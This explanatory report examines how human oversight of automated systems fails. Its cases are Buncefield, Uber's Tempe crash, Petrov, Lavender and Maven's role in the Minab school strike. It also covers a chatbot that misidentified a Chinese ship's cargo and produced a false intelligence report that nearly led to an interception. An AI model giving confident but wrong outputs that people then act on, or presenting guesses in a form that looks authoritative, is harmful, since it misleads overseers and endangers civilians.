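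*Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (a joint body of two British regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency), reports that the tank had three alarms at successively higher levels, which the supervisors relied on to control filling. All three took their reading from the same gauge, so none could sound once it had stuck below the lowest alarm level. An analyst who overlooked this common-cause failure and assumed that each alarm independently failed one time in ten would have expected all three to fail together one time in 1,000. Once the gauge stuck, they were certain to fail together, regardless of the supervisors' skill.

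Two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first overflow, about ten times the 15 minutes that chemical plants look for before counting an operator's response as a safeguard. The extra time did not help because nothing prompted the supervisors to act.

An attentive supervisor might have noticed that the level in Tank 912 was not rising when the tank was supposed to be filling. But the gauging system had only one screen, which could fully display one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. There is also evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline filling Tank 912, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

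Software could have compared the tank level with the filling data for the operators. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the two did not match. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system already had such an alarm, but that it was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 and the operators had not been using it properly.

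Even if the supervisors had noticed the problem, they had no direct way to stop this pipeline. The emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected, and several of them did not know this. They would have had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on a neighbouring site.

### A safety switch disabled by its own test

The tank also had a high-level switch that did not depend on the gauge or on a person. It should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, which then had to return to horizontal. The switch could not work if the lever dropped any lower, so the manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever in place. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they installed the switch without it.

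Technicians left the lever unsecured after this proof test, so the test could cause a hidden failure instead of revealing one. Testing the switch more often would have created more chances to disable it.

The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, but they were not fully independent. The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's fault reporting was poor for both. The gauge, which was the supervisors' main source of information, had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. This kept the depot running, but they did not enter the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

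The switch's manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The regulators also concluded, more generally, that protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside its tanks. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

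The regulators wanted managers to keep supervisors' workloads acceptable and to review any occasion when supervisors worked outside normal limits. Supervisors had been working 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in seven days. Hiring more staff would have eased the pressure, but the supervisors resisted it because they would have lost overtime pay.

### Tempe: seconds to impact and the driver's gaze

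On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat. She had been instructed to watch the road and keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She had a veto role, since the car drove itself unless she intervened.

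Uber had restricted automatic braking in two ways. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Uber's system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it also delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert.

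The table combines the car's data with the video of the operator, as reported by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
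| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
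| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The operator began to steer about a second after looking up, which is not especially slow, but she had looked up too late. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

The system recognised the emergency too late for a human backup to be of much use. It was then travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the road surface allowed a deceleration of about 9 metres per second squared:

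stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. Even if the system had sounded an alert immediately, a driver who waited for it would have had almost no time to react before it was too late to stop. The operator could have prevented the collision only by seeing the pedestrian for herself.

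Volvo's own system might have done better. In simulations that Volvo ran itself, assuming perfect sensors, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In a track test with a dummy, the British research organisation Thatcham found that the same car model either avoided a collision or slowed significantly before hitting the dummy.

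### The safety board's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. According to records, her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking down. That is more than three times the failure rate normally assumed for a plant operator, although many of her glances were short enough to leave time to react.

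The board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is only partly convincing, because she was also deliberately breaking the rules by watching a show, whereas laboratory participants who checked a machine too rarely were usually busy with a task the experimenter had given them. Under either explanation, the safeguard was weak because the operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, the car usually drove well enough without her, and nobody was checking whether she watched the road.

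Uber could have checked on its operators using the car's driver-facing camera, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these figures, because Uber kept records only of the checks that found an infraction.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car also carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for this task and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. It also faulted Uber for having no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and Arizona for its weak oversight of testing.

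When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on and no longer let its own system delay or withhold emergency braking. The system also began to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each car again had two operators. A camera monitored the one in the driver's seat, sounding a chime and notifying a supervisor if that operator looked away for several seconds. Operators could spend no more than four hours per shift in that seat.

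The camera is probably a more dependable remedy than the second person. In the laboratory, pairs missed as many automation failures as individuals did, though a colleague in the next seat would at least discourage an operator from watching television. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require every developer to submit a safety report before testing on public roads, and check whether the report included adequate monitoring of operators. Only 16 developers had submitted such reports voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

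### Which part of the task failed

| | Three Mile Island | Buncefield | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that failed | Diagnosis | Detection | Attention, which left too little time to react |
| Information available | About 100 alarms and a misleading light | A steady reading and no alarm | A pedestrian in plain view |
| Time between the first sign or fault and the harm | About 2 hours | About 2.5 hours | 5.6 seconds |

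In each case, the operators would probably have known what to do if someone had told them what was wrong. They needed to close a backup valve, have a pipeline stopped or press a brake pedal. A drill with a printed card, like those at the chemical plants, would therefore not have revealed any of the three failures, though it might have revealed that the stop button at Buncefield was useless.

The most useful test would have been different for each accident. Trainers could have shown the Three Mile Island crew a valve light that contradicted the pipe temperature. At Buncefield, an engineer could have frozen the gauge reading to see whether anything still warned the supervisors. Uber only needed to watch its existing videos to see how often operators looked away during ordinary work.

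The remedies also left people with different amounts of responsibility. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's control-room changes gave operators better information for diagnosing faults, since no designer could foresee every combination of them in a reactor. Overfilling a tank is a much simpler hazard. An automatic switch can detect it without interpretation, and stopping the flow is usually safe, so the regulators could reasonably take that task away from the supervisors.

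After the crash, Uber strengthened both the automatic braking and the human supervision. It had delayed hard braking because a false alarm could make a car stop suddenly in traffic. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking. Uber found no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at up to 45 mph.

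## Officers who checked machine-made warnings and targets

Officers who check missile warnings or lists of proposed targets usually cannot observe the reported missiles or targets directly, whereas the Uber operator in Tempe could have seen the pedestrian by looking up. Computers and other staff have already combined satellite images, intercepted signals and old records into a conclusion, and the officer may have no way to inspect that source material.

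Most of the evidence about these officers is journalism and testimony, much of it anonymous. Nobody has published recordings comparable to those from the Vincennes. Some accounts are fairly reliable about what happened, but none gives a failure rate for the officers' checks.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that received data from early-warning satellites. His displays showed one US missile launch, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

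Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, Petrov said he had telephoned them and reported a malfunction. He gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles, although any missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon at that stage. He admitted that he had never been certain.

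The first reason was the most valuable because it came from his knowledge of nuclear strategy rather than from the satellites. This made his check partly independent of the machine, unlike the Patriot crew's check in Kuwait.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He could not launch anything himself. The decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leadership, who might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar to confirm it. He stopped a false report, but it is unknown whether that prevented a war.

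Petrov's former commander publicly confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s, so the event is well established. The evidence for Petrov's reasoning is weaker because it depends on what he remembered years later.

One success is also compatible with almost any failure rate. By the formula used for alarm drills, a single trial without a failure gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.95 on the failure rate. Ten successes in ten false warnings would still leave an upper limit of 0.26. Petrov thought that other officers on his rota might have reported an attack, so his success may not be typical even of his own unit. The case also does not show how he would have responded to a real attack, because an officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night.

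### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Its reporting relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. In Keating's summary, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

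The 10 per cent figure is Lavender's error rate, reportedly based on a manual check of several hundred people it had marked. It does not measure how many of the errors officers caught. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be listed wrongly. If 95 of those 100 were men, an officer who checked only each person's sex would catch five errors and miss the other 95, however carefully he checked.

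The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' accounts of what the system did, but less with their accounts of how they checked targets, because a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long officers spent on each target.

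Six insiders gave broadly consistent accounts, which is reasonable evidence that some officers made very brief checks but poor evidence of how common the practice was. The 10 per cent figure is hard to assess without knowing how the military drew the sample or what it counted as an error.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, including about 120 children. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Just Security notes that video and missile fragments suggest the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

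The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, according to The New York Times (2026). When the Defense Intelligence Agency's records reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, they still labelled the building a military target.

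Several people had a chance to correct the label. The table combines press reports with a letter from 25 senators, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in July.

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst examined the site in 2019 | Noted that it seemed to have become a school, in a tool with no connection to the targeting database |
| Analysts reviewed the site again in later years | Nobody updated the database |
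| The targeting software warned that intelligence was old | Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" |
| Optional vetting of the underlying intelligence | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Normal review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Did not remove the school |

The 2019 analyst did the hardest part of the job by recognising the error more than six years before the strike. This would count as a success in an estimate of that person's error probability. The safeguard failed because the analyst's note had no way of reaching the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late.

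Later reviewers could have done little to catch an error if they consulted only the same records, because their checks would all have depended on one source, as the three alarms at Buncefield depended on one gauge. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers without older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target. An internet search would have given them an independent source, because public information showed a school at the site.

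The ignored warnings are the most troubling part of the account because the software had prompted people to look again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this claim to three sources who spoke to CNN. The claim is therefore less well supported than the finding about outdated data, which several news organisations have reported from people familiar with the military's investigation.

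### What part AI had

The US military planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and can suggest and rank targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Decoder instead reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, which is a different claim because forces can strike targets that no model suggested.

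Former officials told Albergotti that people were to blame for Minab. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision.

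These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have retrieved and recommended a site that human analysts had mislabelled years earlier, and an officer could then have approved it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had in selecting targets and at what point people reviewed its work. The investigation that might answer these questions reportedly reached senior officials in April, but the Pentagon had still not released it in late November.

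### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

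More flags will help only if officers act on them, and before Minab they reportedly did not. A stronger safeguard would be an interlock that kept a target with old intelligence locked until an analyst had examined a recent image. A spurious stop would usually do less harm than in air defence, because a building will still be there the next day. Commanders might object that postponing part of an opening attack gives up surprise.

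*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would come too late to protect the first school, but it could stop the same database error from causing a second strike.

### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

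A special operations analyst gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error, because it made a chatbot's guess look like the documents commanders normally trust.

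Officials caught the error just before the operation by reading the report more closely. They "dug deeper" and found that the analyst had used AI, according to a passage from CNN's story quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN's account does not identify those officials or explain what made them look. The analyst's own review had missed the error, as had any review the report received as it circulated.

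This rescue was possible because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, which gave officials far more time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. A note on the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the same scrutiny before any aircraft took off.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. Her comparison is a reason not to blame the chatbot for everything, since the analyst could have checked its answer against the cargo manifest.

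The evidence comes from one news organisation, CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, two describing the boarding party and two the aircraft. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the military did not comment. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and Minab, and to look for similar failures that the Pentagon had not disclosed, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Such a search could show whether people usually catch these failures, even at a late stage, or were lucky in this case.

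### How many minutes each target gets

The time available for a check depends on how many people share the work:

minutes per review = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war is not public, so this table uses assumed numbers. Each reviewer works ten hours a day, and each of 1,000 targets gets one review.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target with one day | Minutes per target with two days |
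|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 120 |

A second, separate review of every target would halve these times. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one officer could review all 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours.

Where reviewers spend their time matters when they are scarce. Suppose ten of the 1,000 targets are wrong and ten reviewers have one day. A six-minute check catches 20 per cent of errors. A 30-minute check, with recent images and a search of public sources, catches 90 per cent, but the reviewers have time for only 200 of these.

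| How the ten reviewers spend the day | Wrong targets they catch, on average |
|---|---|
| Six minutes on every target | 2 of 10 |
| 30 minutes on 200 targets picked at random | 1.8 of 10 |
| 30 minutes on the 200 targets with the oldest intelligence, if 8 of the 10 errors are among them | 7.2 of 10 |

Warnings about old intelligence can help more than extra staff if the age of intelligence predicts errors. Five times as many reviewers could give all 1,000 targets the longer check and would catch nine errors.

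The one-day limit is too strict for a target like the base at Minab, which the military had kept on a list for years. According to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war. In two weeks, ten reviewers would have had 84 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, so the enemy's speed would not explain a failure to look closely.

New targets found during the fighting are a harder case. O'Connor reports that forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day. Checking each one for 30 minutes would take 22 reviewers working ten hours a day. A large military has that many people, but trained ones may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could already barely fill targeting jobs in 2017.

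### Judgement or formality

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws on his own mistake to argue for keeping a person in charge of lethal decisions. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, and he gave permission to fire. The fire hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide because ground combat requires judging intent. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

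Human judgement failed in his example, so it supports using the machine to challenge the officer more strongly than it supports the officer's superiority. Pentagon data from 2024 give his conclusion some support. According to Air Force Times, Maven then identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are now old, and object recognition was not the main problem at Minab, because the official record was wrong.

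The legal argument does not depend on people being more accurate. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that at Minab the US military clearly failed to take the precautions the law of war requires. A person can take responsibility for such a failure, as Ramos did when he told his commander the decision had been his. A person can also refuse to approve a strike. Both require enough time and information to find a reason to refuse, and Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum for time or information.

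Critics argue that at high speed the officer's approval becomes a formality. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate, and that a design flaw in the software can have outsized effects. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses also warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. Laboratory evidence of participants deferring to a robot in simulated drone strikes gives that warning some support.

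Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. Against a mobile missile launcher about to fire, a delay of half an hour could cost lives. There is much less reason to hurry when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for a decade. Shanahan warns of officers relying too heavily on machine outputs, but he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

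Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, thinks that the choice between human and machine matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks could also provide the missing figure for how often reviewers fail to catch errors, if they covered rejected targets as well as approved ones. If reviewers correctly rejected 30 of 1,000 proposed targets, and a later audit found that ten of those they approved were also wrong, they would have missed ten of the 40 errors, or 25 per cent. An audit of only the approved targets would show an error rate of about 1 per cent.
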